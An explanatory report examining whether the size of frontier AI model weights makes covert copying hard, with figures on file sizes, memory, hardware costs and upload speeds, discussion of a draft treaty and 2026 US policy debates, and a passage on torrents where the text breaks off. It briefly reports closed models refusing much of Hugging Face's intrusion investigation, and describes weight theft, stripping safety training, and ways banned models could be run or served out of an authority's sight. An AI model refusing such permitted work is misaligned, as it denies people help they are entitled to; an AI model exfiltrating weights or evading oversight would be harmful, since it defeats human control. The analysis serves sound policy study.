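# Does the file size of frontier AI models make them hard to spread in secret?

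## The argument from file size and what it is meant to show

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the parameters by running the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting them to make its output slightly better. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of parameters at hundreds of billions to trillions. The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. A trillion parameters at eight bits each fill one terabyte, as much as the whole drive of many laptops.

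According to one argument, the size of these files would make a government ban on certain models easier to enforce, because people who wanted the banned models would have to pass the files around, and files that large are hard to share in secret. The opposite view is that fast connections, cheap disks and file-sharing networks have made size irrelevant.

Secrecy matters because whoever has the file effectively has the model, since the weights contain what it learned in training. With suitable hardware, that person can run the model without an account or the developer's knowledge. According to a Just Security article on export controls for AI outputs, an adversary with the weights can deploy the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to develop a competing system. One such modification is removing the safety training, which MacCarthy (2026) reports takes only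 minutes in some cases, in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a spectrum of how much developers release. Users of a closed model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, send queries to the company's servers and get answers back without receiving the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download but keeps the methods that produced them private. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its training code and information about its training data.

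In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes Claude, that it needed a license to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody can disable a model this way once its file is on someone else's disk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, likewise describes release as irreversible.

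### Why a ban has to deal with copies

A ban on some models is therefore partly a ban on copying them. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, have published a draft treaty that would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), about a third of what the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval. To enforce these limits, the treaty would require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility.

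The draft offers much less on weights. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of these would be in open circulation by the time a treaty took effect, and the commentary concedes that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". The draft instead caps further training of such models at 10^23 operations. Its articles on training, chips and research do not require anyone to search for weights or delete them. Scanning and takedown would be a backstop for such a treaty. If someone broke the training limit and the file got out, authorities could look for copies on hosting sites and networks and have them removed before many people ran the model. Scher and colleagues write that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, controlling training is no longer enough, and controls on use would be more invasive.

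Hosting platforms already remove AI models on a small scale, targeting image generators that people have adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing such material, describes the usual method. A platform keeps a list of hashes, short codes computed from the exact contents of known files, and blocks any upload whose hash is on the list. This catches exact copies but misses versions with minor changes. A platform could also inspect a model's weights, the numbers stored in the file, but *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which also covers intimate images made without consent, calls weights "large and unwieldy to analyze directly". Large size therefore makes a model harder to scan, but it might also help platforms spot copies, since a lightly modified copy is normally about as large as the original and stands out just as much.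 However, size alone can't identify a banned model, because a permitted model of the same design makes an equally large file.

### The five premises

Set out in full, the argument from file size runs:

1. The weights of frontier models are very large.
2. Files that large are slow or costly to move and keep.
3. Transfers that large attract notice.
4. Nobody can make the file much smaller without losing the capability.
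5. No much smaller model will soon have the same capability.

The argument is meant to show that covert distribution is hard. Covert distribution means passing on weights without an enforcing authority learning that the transfer happened or who took part.

According to premises 1 to 3, the file is large, so moving it takes time or money, so somebody sees it happen. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to rule out two ways around this. People might shrink the file, for example by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Or they might get hold of a different, smaller model that does the same work, either because someone trained it on the large model's outputs (distillation) or because training methods have improved. If either way is open, the conclusion can fail even if premises 1 to 3 are true of the original file.

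Premise 1 can be checked by measurement, at least for open-weight models, whose files anyone can inspect. Premise 2 depends on the year and on who is making the transfer, since one that ties up a household connection may be routine for a university. Premise 3 is ambiguous, because a network operator may notice that a customer sent a terabyte overnight without knowing what it was. Distribution stops being covert only if the authority learns that weights changed hands, or at least has grounds to investigate a particular sender.

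Practical experience already gives some evidence against premise 4. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a large hosting platform for open models, was investigating an intrusion into its systems and found that closed models refused much of the work. It turned to a quantized version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Brookings reports that this version helped to work out how the intrusion had happened. The case shows a compressed model doing skilled security work, though it doesn't show that models can be compressed without any loss in performance. Premise 5 is the only one about the future, and because it contains the word "soon", even its defenders should expect it to stop being true eventually.

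What counts as "hard" also depends on who is trying to spread the file. A file too large for a curious student to handle on a home connection may not slow a foreign intelligence service at all, and a ban might be aimed at either.

### First copy and onward copying

Discussions of whether anyone can contain a model's weights often mix up two questions. One is about the first copy, which leaves the developer's systems without permission, for example through a break-in or a disloyal employee. The other is about onward copying, which is all copying after that.

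Stopping the first copy depends on premises 1, 2 and 3, and on a mild form of premise 4. Conditions favor the defender because the file starts in a known place, the developer runs the surrounding network and knows what normal traffic looks like, and some AI companies limit outgoing data to prevent such copying. Premise 4 matters because a compressed file would leave faster, but the defense still works if the compressed file is still conspicuous. Premise 5 doesn't affect whether this file escapes, but it does affect how much guarding it achieves. However, a single escape is enough for the defense to fail, and detecting a transfer after it has finished doesn't undo it.

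For onward copying, the argument needs all five premises, and conditions are less favorable to them. There is no single boundary to watch, and every recipient is a possible new source. Once one person has compressed the file, everyone further along can have the smaller version. Recipients mostly want the capability, so a smaller model that matches the forbidden one suits them equally well. However, an authority can settle for less than complete success. Detecting a copy after the event can still lead to a seizure or a prosecution, and a ban achieves something if it leaves a few hundred people with a model instead of a million.

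Image generators give some idea of how models spread when file size is little obstacle. *Monet* (2026) studies publicly shared text-to-image models tailored for harmful services, many of them add-on files far smaller than frontier weights. Original platforms had already banned about 12% of the harmful models on CivArchive, an archive that publishes no takedown procedure, but the public could still get them. Two repositories on Hugging Face held the same 9,982 files. If the argument from size is right, forbidden frontier weights should have fewer mirrors, and those mirrors should take longer to appear.

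The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so there is no first copy to stop. If the model is banned later, copies are already on disks around the world, and there is no transfer of those copies left to detect. *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce*, an article in the trade magazine Open Source For You, reports that US officials acknowledge this about Chinese models that companies have downloaded and run on their own machines.

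### The 2026 debate on enforcing a ban

The American debate in 2026 was mostly about open-weight models. In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that both the US and Chinese governments had signaled plans to rein them in. Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist, and Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions of its own. Just Security reported in August that 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, had signed a letter against restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban but favored policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported that the United States had enacted no blanket ban as of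 July 28.

Some opponents objected to the harm a ban could do and did not address whether it was feasible. Brookings argued that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. The Atlantic Council pointed to milder measures, such as prosecuting trade-secret theft, restricting access to advanced chips and declining to buy particular products. These measures all leave private companies free to run public weights.

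The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, makes the stronger claim that a ban would not work: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." He argues that a US ban would therefore stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad downloaded the files. Taken literally, "in minutes" contradicts premise 2, but Peng is describing the open sharing of a file that is legal to host. That speed is weak evidence about how easily a model would circulate after the hosts had deleted it and possession had become an offense.

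MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejects Peng's conclusion, though he too calls a blanket ban on open models a terrible idea. He wants the government to review the safety of advanced models, open and closed, and ban those that fail. He argues that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from a cloud company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach those services. He compares such a ban to gun control and the laws against copyright infringement and child pornography, which governments maintain although some people break them. He expects that outlawed models would go underground and that ordinary companies would find them as unattractive as anything else on the dark web.

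MacCarthy's case does not depend on file size. It would be just as strong for a one-gigabyte model, because it rests on access points, meaning the sites people download from and the computers they rent. It is also weaker than he makes it sound. Someone who has their own hardware and gets a copy from an acquaintance needs neither, and MacCarthy himself places the real enforcement problem in offshore facilities and in companies and customers beyond the reach of US law, which he proposes to address through cooperation with China. If the argument from size matters, it matters for people who can avoid the regulated hosts and clouds.

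How much the gap matters depends on what the ban is for. Pressure on access points is probably enough to keep an unsafe model out of ordinary business use. But MacCarthy also cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. If the ban is meant to prevent that kind of attack, deterring companies while a few determined groups still have the file misses the people it most needs to stop.

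Writers in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law, took up enforceability in the autumn. Khawam takes a position between Peng's and MacCarthy's, arguing that developers lose control once weights are public but that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. There are also constitutional obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but wants free-speech protections in any licensing regime regardless. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A court could strike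 down a takedown order regardless of the file's size.

If controlling the distribution of files works poorly, the obvious alternative is to control hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper skeptical of restrictions on access, calls weights "instantly distributable digital files", closer to encryption than to centrifuges, and argues for moving governance to the hardware. The MIRI draft, which would restrict AI far more severely, also focuses most of its enforcement on hardware. A very large file may be a bigger obstacle to running a frontier model than to copying it, because a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips. The largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total.

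## How large the weights are and what it takes to run them

Checking premise 1, that the weights are very large, takes one line of arithmetic:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. *Kimi K3*, the developer's description on Hugging Face of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, long a common format for publishing models, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes, which works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter.

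Moonshot stores most of the weights in MXFP4, a format that gives each parameter four bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the format groups parameters into blocks of 32 and gives each block a shared 8-bit scaling factor. That adds a quarter of a bit per parameter, for 4.25 in all. The remaining gap is about what we would expect if Moonshot kept a small part of the model at higher precision. Moonshot simulated the low precision during the later stages of training so that the model learned to work with it, which means the four-bit version isn't a cut-down copy of a better one.

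The repository data for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 list the number of parameters in each format, which allows a more exact check of the formula (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). About 751.2 billion parameters take one byte each and 2.1 billion take two, so the formula predicts 755.4 gigabytes. The repository holds 755.7 gigabytes, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent.

### Published sizes

The table below gives the sizes of five open-weight models from 2026 and, for comparison, one from 2024. The 2026 models are all mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word).

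| Model | Parameters | Used per token | File size | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | about 890 GB (estimate) | 4.5 (assumed) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | about 1,100 GB | 8.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 756 GB | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | about 160 GB (estimate) | 4.5 (assumed) |
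| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB (calculated) | 16 |

The two DeepSeek sizes are estimates. DeepSeek lists the parameter counts and the formats, which are four bits for the experts and eight for most of the rest. These formats are close to Moonshot's, so the estimates multiply DeepSeek's parameter counts by K3's 4.5 bits per parameter. The parameter count for Mistral Large 4 comes from Mistral, its French developer, and the file size comes from Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a guide to running the model on one's own machines.

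Parameter counts also vary a little with what people include. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* lists that model at 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Hugging Face's *GLM 5.3 W4AFP8* describes GLM-5.3 as having the same architecture. The GLM-5.3 repository contains about 9 billion more parameters, probably from an additional layer that speeds up generation by guessing upcoming tokens. A difference of about one percent is too small to affect whether file size makes these models hard to spread in secret.

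Storage format matters far more. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and at 16 bits per parameter the formula gives 810 gigabytes. K3 has seven times as many parameters in less than twice as many bytes. The same model can also be stored at different sizes. According to JANGQ-AI's *GLM-5.3-FP8*, GLM-5.3 takes about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits and 756 gigabytes at eight, and further quantization would make it smaller still. An inspector who knew only that the banned model was a 1.5-terabyte file would miss the smaller versions.

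A large model's weights can also be split across many files. Hugging Face hosts a copy of K3 as 118 files, 96 of which hold the weights, and most of those are about 17 gigabytes each. GLM-5.3 comes in 141 pieces. Nobody has to move a terabyte as a single file, but a recipient needs every piece before the model will work as intended.

Premise 1 is therefore true but imprecise, because "large" describes both V4-Flash and K3, which is ten times its size. A transfer that would be awkward at 1.56 terabytes might be unremarkable at 160 gigabytes, about the size of one big video game. Anyone who relies on the argument from size should therefore say which model they mean.

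### The sizes of closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models. This leaves a gap in the argument, since a stolen closed model is one of the main things a ban would have to deal with. Unofficial reports in 2023 put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI did not confirm the figure, and it is a poor guide to the size of the company's models in 2026.

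One could guess from test scores that the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are as large as Moonshot's K3 or somewhat larger, though ability may be a poor guide to size. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, against 88.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3% when neither could use tools.

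The guess is weak, because training affects test scores too much for anyone to infer a model's size from them. Models of very different sizes can have similar abilities, and the smaller one is sometimes better. On the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, GLM-5.3 scored 40% and K3 only 21%, though K3 has nearly four times as many parameters. Mistral published these scores in October 2026, when it released the weights of Large 4.

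The size of a model is limited by hardware, because the company has to fit it into the memory of the chips that serve it. The largest tightly linked racks on sale, with 72 Nvidia chips, hold roughly 20 terabytes. Nothing public suggests that a model needs anywhere near that much. A hypothetical model with ten trillion parameters, stored as compactly as K3, would take about 5.6 terabytes. The rest of the argument should probably allow for closed models of anything from a few hundred gigabytes to several terabytes.

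### Why the whole model has to be in memory

A large model is hard to run because it generates one token at a time, and the processor has to read a large share of the weights for each token. A disk is too slow for this, so the operator first loads the weights into memory, which is much faster but costs much more per gigabyte.

As a rule of thumb, a machine needs somewhat more memory than the size of the model file. Unsloth recommends leaving room beyond the weights for the operating system and for the model's stored record of the conversation, which grows with the length of the text. For the eight-bit version of Mistral Large 4, a file of 1,115 gigabytes, it lists 1.2 terabytes of memory. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a similar requirement of a server with eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and over a terabyte of GPU memory.

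It might seem unnecessary to keep all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters in memory, or even to copy them all, because the model uses only a fraction of them for any given token. K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, under 4%.

K3 has 93 layers, and all but one of them contain 896 experts each, which are separate blocks of parameters. In each of those layers, a small component called a router selects a new set of 16 experts for each token, and two further experts work on every token. If the router chose at random, a passage of 250 tokens, or about 190 words, would use 99% of the experts in each layer at least once. In practice it uses some experts more than others, but nobody can tell in advance which ones a conversation will need. Despite their name, the experts don't correspond neatly to subjects, so a user interested only in chemistry cannot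 download just the chemistry experts. Some people do remove rarely used experts to save space, but that is a way of compressing the model and has its own drawbacks.

The mixture-of-experts design changes what kind of machine is suitable. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't use this design and needs all its parameters for every token, so at 16 bits its processor must read 810 gigabytes per token. K3 is about twice as large on disk, but its processor reads perhaps a tenth as much per token. Recent large models therefore need a lot of memory but can use slower memory than Llama needs, which helps people who can't get the best AI chips.

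### How slow is a model that runs from disk?

Someone whose machine has too little memory for the whole model can still keep the experts on a solid-state drive and read them in as the router selects them, but this is slow. According to the dimensions on K3's model card, each expert has about 33 million parameters, and each token uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers. That comes to roughly 49 billion parameters, or 26 gigabytes, per token. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token takes nearly four seconds, even if the machine has enough memory (a hundred gigabytes or so) to hold the parts of the model that every token uses.

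That would be tolerable for a one-line answer, but K3 always reasons at length before it replies. A hard question can easily take 10,000 tokens, or about ten hours. Long agent tasks, such as searching a large program for security flaws, can run to millions of tokens and would take weeks or months. Faster drives, or several at once, would shorten the wait by a small factor. V4-Flash uses only about 7 gigabytes per token in total, so it would need a second or less for each one.

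Ordinary server memory is a middle option between disks and AI chips. A modern server can hold two terabytes of it and read about 500 gigabytes a second. K3 must read at least 58 gigabytes per token, so such a server could produce at most eight tokens a second, a little faster than most people read. Real servers fall short of this limit, often by a factor of two or more, but a patient user could still do useful work with K3 without any AI chips.

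### Which machines can run which models

The next table compares the memory of several machines with the size of the published files. For multi-chip machines, memory is the number of chips multiplied by the memory of each.

| Machine | Memory | Largest of the five 2026 models that fits as published |
|---|---|---|
| High-end laptop | 128 GB | none |
| High-end desktop | 256 GB | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
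| Server with 8 Nvidia H100 chips | 640 GB | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
| Server with 8 H200 chips | 1,128 GB | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Two servers with 16 H100 chips | 1,280 GB | Mistral Large 4 |
| Server with 8 B300 chips | over 2,000 GB | Kimi K3 |

The last row matches Hugging Face and Dell's joint model page, which lists one machine as compatible with K3, a server with B300 chips. Similarly, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists the H100 and H200 as the chips used to test that model.

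Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s in 2025 at $500,000, or about $31,000 per chip. At that rate, eight chips cost about $250,000 without the rest of the server, and H200s and B300s are newer and more expensive. Half a million dollars is a reasonable guess for a server that runs K3 as published. It would also draw 10 kilowatts or more under load, several times what a household socket can supply. V4-Flash fits on a desktop computer that cost several thousand dollars at 2025 prices.

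Compressed versions need less hardware, which moves every model up the table by a row or two. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral's own compressed version of Large 4 runs on four B200 or B300 chips instead of eight. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores K3's experts at 2.5 bits and fits the model on one server with eight H200s. 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes versions of V4-Flash of 81 and 91 gigabytes running on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one peaked at about 26 tokens a second and fell to about 15, still faster than people read, once the laptop had heated up. 42ailab warns that these versions are lower in quality than the official one and fail more often on complex tasks.

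The draft treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100s, which don't have enough memory to hold K3, the largest open model, as published. Excluding K3 is a side effect, because the limit is based on processing power and was chosen with training in mind. Memory doesn't rise in step with processing power. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Sixteen H200s would therefore also be within the limit, and their 2,256 gigabytes of memory are enough for K3. The server with two terabytes of ordinary memory contains no AI chips and would fall far below the limit. A treaty meant to stop people from running large models as well as training them would also need a limit on memory, which would cover a great many ordinary database servers.

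### The memory shortage of 2026

Most of the cost of running a very large model slowly is memory. The 2026 shortage of memory chips therefore makes the cheap options, a desktop with an unusually large memory or a server with two terabytes of it, much more expensive. Higher memory prices also add to the cost of a half-million-dollar AI server, but they may prevent a hobbyist or a small group from running the model at all.

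High prices and shortages help an enforcer somewhat, but it would be unwise to count on them. High prices affect legal and illegal users alike, and they don't affect machines that people already own, including the many servers with large memories at universities and companies. Shortages also end when manufacturers build more capacity, and a file copied before then will still work.

### A few holders serving many users

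Many people can use a large model without owning any of this hardware. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, says that most release-day commentary confused being able to download K3 with being able to run it. It also lists ways to use K3 without having a GPU. In each, someone else holds the weights and the customer sends queries over the internet.

On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, so users can have K3 write that much for $15 without buying the machine needed to run it, which costs perhaps half a million dollars.

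Prices can be this low because one server works for many people at once. When the processor reads an expert from memory, it can apply that expert to all the users' tokens that need it before moving on to the next. Reading the weights is the slow part, so serving 50 users together costs much less than 50 times as much as serving one. In the same way, if ten groups had a banned model's weights and suitable servers, thousands of people could use the model, and only those ten groups would have to deal with the size of the file.

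Running a secret service for many users is a strong reply to the argument from size, since it makes most of the copying unnecessary. But it exposes the operator more than handing over a disk, after which the two parties may never have to deal with each other again. The operator has to keep a power-hungry machine online, stay in touch with users and usually take payment from them, all of which leave traces for as long as the service runs. Users also have to trust a stranger with their questions, which someone planning a serious crime may be reluctant to do. And the service is a better target for the police than thousands of secret copies would be, because one successful raid cuts off every customer at once, whereas a raid on one holder of a file leaves all the other copies in place.

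Moonshot's license for K3 reflects the importance of hosts. Anyone can download the weights, but according to Willison, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. These large hosts are few and easy to find, and governments can put pressure on them, as MacCarthy argues, unless they operate offshore. In that case, anyone with an internet connection could use the model, and the government at home would have to try to block a website.

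The reply also doesn't depend on large numbers of users, because a criminal organization or state agency that wants a model for its own use needs only one server. A cost of half a million dollars would stop nearly all individuals but hardly any intelligence services. For groups in between, the cost is substantial but not prohibitive. Renting computers by the hour lowers it a great deal, but the cloud company may notice what is running on its machines.

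### Copying without using

The difference between what it takes to copy a model and what it takes to run it is thus greatest for the largest models. The *GLM-5.3* repository had recorded 442,064 downloads, though automated systems inflate that count by fetching the same files repeatedly. Even if only one download in a hundred gave a new owner a complete copy, more than 4,000 owners would have one, and probably not all of them have an eight-chip server to run the model at full speed. For V4-Flash there is almost no difference, since a desktop that can store the file can usually run it too.

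An enforcer who counted copies would therefore overstate how many people can use a banned model today, but not how many may be able to use it later. Someone who has K3 on a disk but no machine that can run it can keep the disk until memory is cheaper or someone finds a way to shrink the model further. They can then run it without a new transfer that an authority could detect.

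## Sending terabytes over ordinary internet connections

Before anyone can keep Kimi K3 on a disk, the file has to get there. According to premise 2, files this large are slow or costly to move. For a transfer over the internet, the time is easy to work out:

time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

K3's 1.56 terabytes are 12.48 trillion bits. Sending them takes 7.2 days at 20 megabits per second (Mbit/s), about 35 hours at 100 Mbit/s, and about 3.5 hours at one gigabit per second (Gbit/s). Real transfers take somewhat longer, because few connections hold their full speed for days and some of the capacity is used for addressing and error checking.

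All of these speeds are common in homes. A transfer runs at the sender's upload speed or the recipient's download speed, whichever is lower. Uploading is several times slower than downloading on most home connections.

### Why uploading is the slow part

Ookla runs Speedtest, a popular tool for measuring one's own internet connection. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* gives the company's median US speeds for the first quarter of 2026 as 316 Mbit/s for downloads and 68 Mbit/s for uploads. At those speeds, a household could download K3 in 11 hours but would need 51 hours to send it to someone else.

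The gap between download and upload speeds is widest on cable networks, which use the same wire for both and have traditionally reserved most of its capacity for downloads because customers mostly watch video. OpenVault (2026), which analyzes traffic for broadband companies, found that the average US cable plan offers 609 Mbit/s down and 47 Mbit/s up. Uploads are also much slower than downloads in Speedtest's figures, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because OpenVault's are the speeds that companies sell and Speedtest's are the speeds that reach customers' devices, often over Wi-Fi.

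The table applies the formula to K3 and to DeepSeek V4-Flash, the smallest of the 2026 models described above.

| Connection | Speed | Kimi K3 (1,560 GB) | V4-Flash (about 160 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow home upload | 20 Mbit/s | 7.2 days | 18 hours |
| Average US cable plan, upload | 47 Mbit/s | 3.1 days | 7.5 hours |
| US median upload | 68 Mbit/s | 2.1 days | 5.2 hours |
| US median download | 316 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 1.1 hours |
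| Gigabit fiber | 1 Gbit/s | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| Fast server connection | 10 Gbit/s | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |

An upload speed of 20 Mbit/s is slow for an American city but ordinary. It is the minimum the US regulator accepts as broadband, according to Telecompetitor's *Starlink nearing full FCC broadband compliance*, and the satellite service Starlink reached it in only 22 states in the second half of 2025. T-Mobile's home wireless service had a median upload speed of 18 Mbit/s in the second quarter of 2026, IEEE ComSoc reports. The British site ISPreview reports a worldwide average upload speed of 19.9 Mbit/s, based on browser tests in 119 countries. The same tests found a median download speed of 33.9 Mbit/s, at which downloading K3 would take more than four days.

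On fiber, uploads are almost as fast as downloads. IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report* gives AT&T Fiber's medians as 375 Mbit/s down and 321 Mbit/s up. That upload speed is fast enough to send K3 overnight. Cable companies are also giving uploads a larger share of their bandwidth. In areas where the US cable company Spectrum has upgraded most of its network this way, the median upload speed rose almost elevenfold in two years, to 224 Mbit/s, according to Telecompaper's *Speedtest analysis highlights cable uplink progress in US and Canada*. Speeds on the older networks barely changed.

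These improvements don't necessarily make premise 2 less true each year, because the files are growing too. K3's files are nearly twice as large as those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released two years earlier. OpenVault found that the upload speed of the average cable plan rose 34% in a year, or about 80% over two years at that rate. If both trends continued, a typical cable customer would need about as long to send the largest open model in 2028 as in 2026. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and when a provider switches to fiber, its customers' upload speeds increase by far more than file sizes have.

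### How K3 compares with a household's normal traffic

The average US cable household used 711 gigabytes a month in the second quarter of 2026, uploads and downloads combined, and the median household used 482. Usage is similar in some other rich countries. In New Zealand, homes on the main fiber network averaged 741 gigabytes in September (Bennett, 2026, *Chorus data use climbs. Spark takes 5G lead in latest report*).

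One download of K3 is therefore a little more than two months of an average household's traffic. Added to that household's normal use, it would bring the month's total to about 2.3 terabytes. OpenVault found that nearly a quarter of cable customers already exceed one terabyte a month, 5.9% exceed two, and only 0.23% exceed five.

Sending K3 is much further from normal. The average cable household uploaded 58 gigabytes a month, so a single copy equals more than two years of its uploads. Telecompaper's *Global Q3 uploads reach over 59.4 GB per subscriber* puts the average a year earlier at 48 gigabytes, so uploads are rising quickly, but they would have to rise many times over before a terabyte looked ordinary.

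Most households leave nearly all their upload capacity idle. A cable customer who uploaded at 47 Mbit/s nonstop for a month could send about 15 terabytes, or nearly ten copies of K3. Faster connections don't change people's habits much. OpenVault's *OVBI* (2026) compared customers of one provider who had fiber at 677 Mbit/s in both directions with others who had cable at 17 Mbit/s up. The fiber customers could upload 39 times as fast but uploaded only 66% more. Ordinary connections already have the capacity to send weights, but such a transfer would be unusual because so few people use that capacity.

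Data caps could make a transfer costly even when it isn't slow. For years Comcast, one of the largest US providers, capped customers in much of its territory at 1.2 terabytes a month, less than the size of K3. But customers could exceed the cap for $10 per 50 gigabytes, up to $100 a month, and the plans Comcast introduced in mid-2025 have no cap. A hundred dollars might deter a casual downloader but is trivial compared with the price of the half-million-dollar server that runs K3 at full speed. Mobile and satellite connections often have much lower caps, which are a more serious obstacle.

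Downloads of Grand Theft Auto VI in November 2026 showed how much data ordinary households can receive at once. Internet providers put the game's size at 190 to 212 gigabytes, which is larger than V4-Flash. *Virgin Media O2, BT, EE, Comcast, Openreach and toob Report Record Broadband* (Baburajan K, 2026) reports that the game made up about 24% of Comcast's peak traffic and produced the two busiest days in the network's history. The British provider Virgin Media O2 said customers on its fastest plan could download the game in under 15 minutes. At that rate, K3 would take about two hours to download.

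The game is good evidence that 200 gigabytes is not too much for a home user to download. It is weaker evidence about a banned model, because publishers distribute games from large commercial servers, many of them close to the customer, and players don't have to upload anything. A group sharing forbidden weights would have no such servers, at least not openly, and would have to find the upload capacity itself.

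### Can weights spread "in minutes"?

Tony Peng claims that published weights spread around the world in minutes. By the same formula, moving K3 in ten minutes takes about 21 Gbit/s, which almost no home connection can reach. That is more than 60 times the median US download speed and about 300 times the median upload speed.

Large AI servers in data centers are often connected at 100 Gbit/s or more, fast enough to transfer K3 in about two minutes if the storage at both ends kept up. A cloud company that copied the weights from Hugging Face on release day could plausibly have had them within an hour. Peng's claim is closer to the truth for smaller models, even in homes. Downloading V4-Flash in ten minutes requires about 2 Gbit/s, roughly the speed of the fastest widely sold home plans.

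A link to the file can reach everyone in minutes, but the weights take hours to download on a fast connection and days on a slow one. An authority that wanted to stop a release would therefore have some time after the announcement before most people had working copies, though only a day or so if a fast host was serving the file.

### How a torrent spreads the work of uploading

If one person at home sends a file to many others, every copy has to pass through the same slow upload connection. A torrent avoids this by having the recipients upload to each other.

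The person who starts a torrent divides the file into pieces and computes a hash of each one. A small torrent file lists these hashes, and anyone who opens it can find other people who are sharing the same data, often through a server called a tracker. The tracker keeps a list of participants but holds no part of the file. Each participant's software then requests different pieces from different people, usually starting with the rarest. It checks each piece against its hash, rejects any that are corrupted or altered, and offers the valid ones to others without waiting for the whole file to arrive. Someone who has all the pieces and keeps uploading is called a seeder.

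K3's 1.56 terabytes would divide into about 46,500 pieces of about 34 megabytes each. The hashes of these pieces would take up about one megabyte, so the torrent file would be small enough to attach to an email.

Networking textbooks compare the two methods by the least time that each could take to get a file to everyone. The formulas use these symbols:

- N is the number of recipients.
- F is the size of the file in bits.
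- u_s is the sender's upload speed.
- d_min is the download speed of the slowest recipient.
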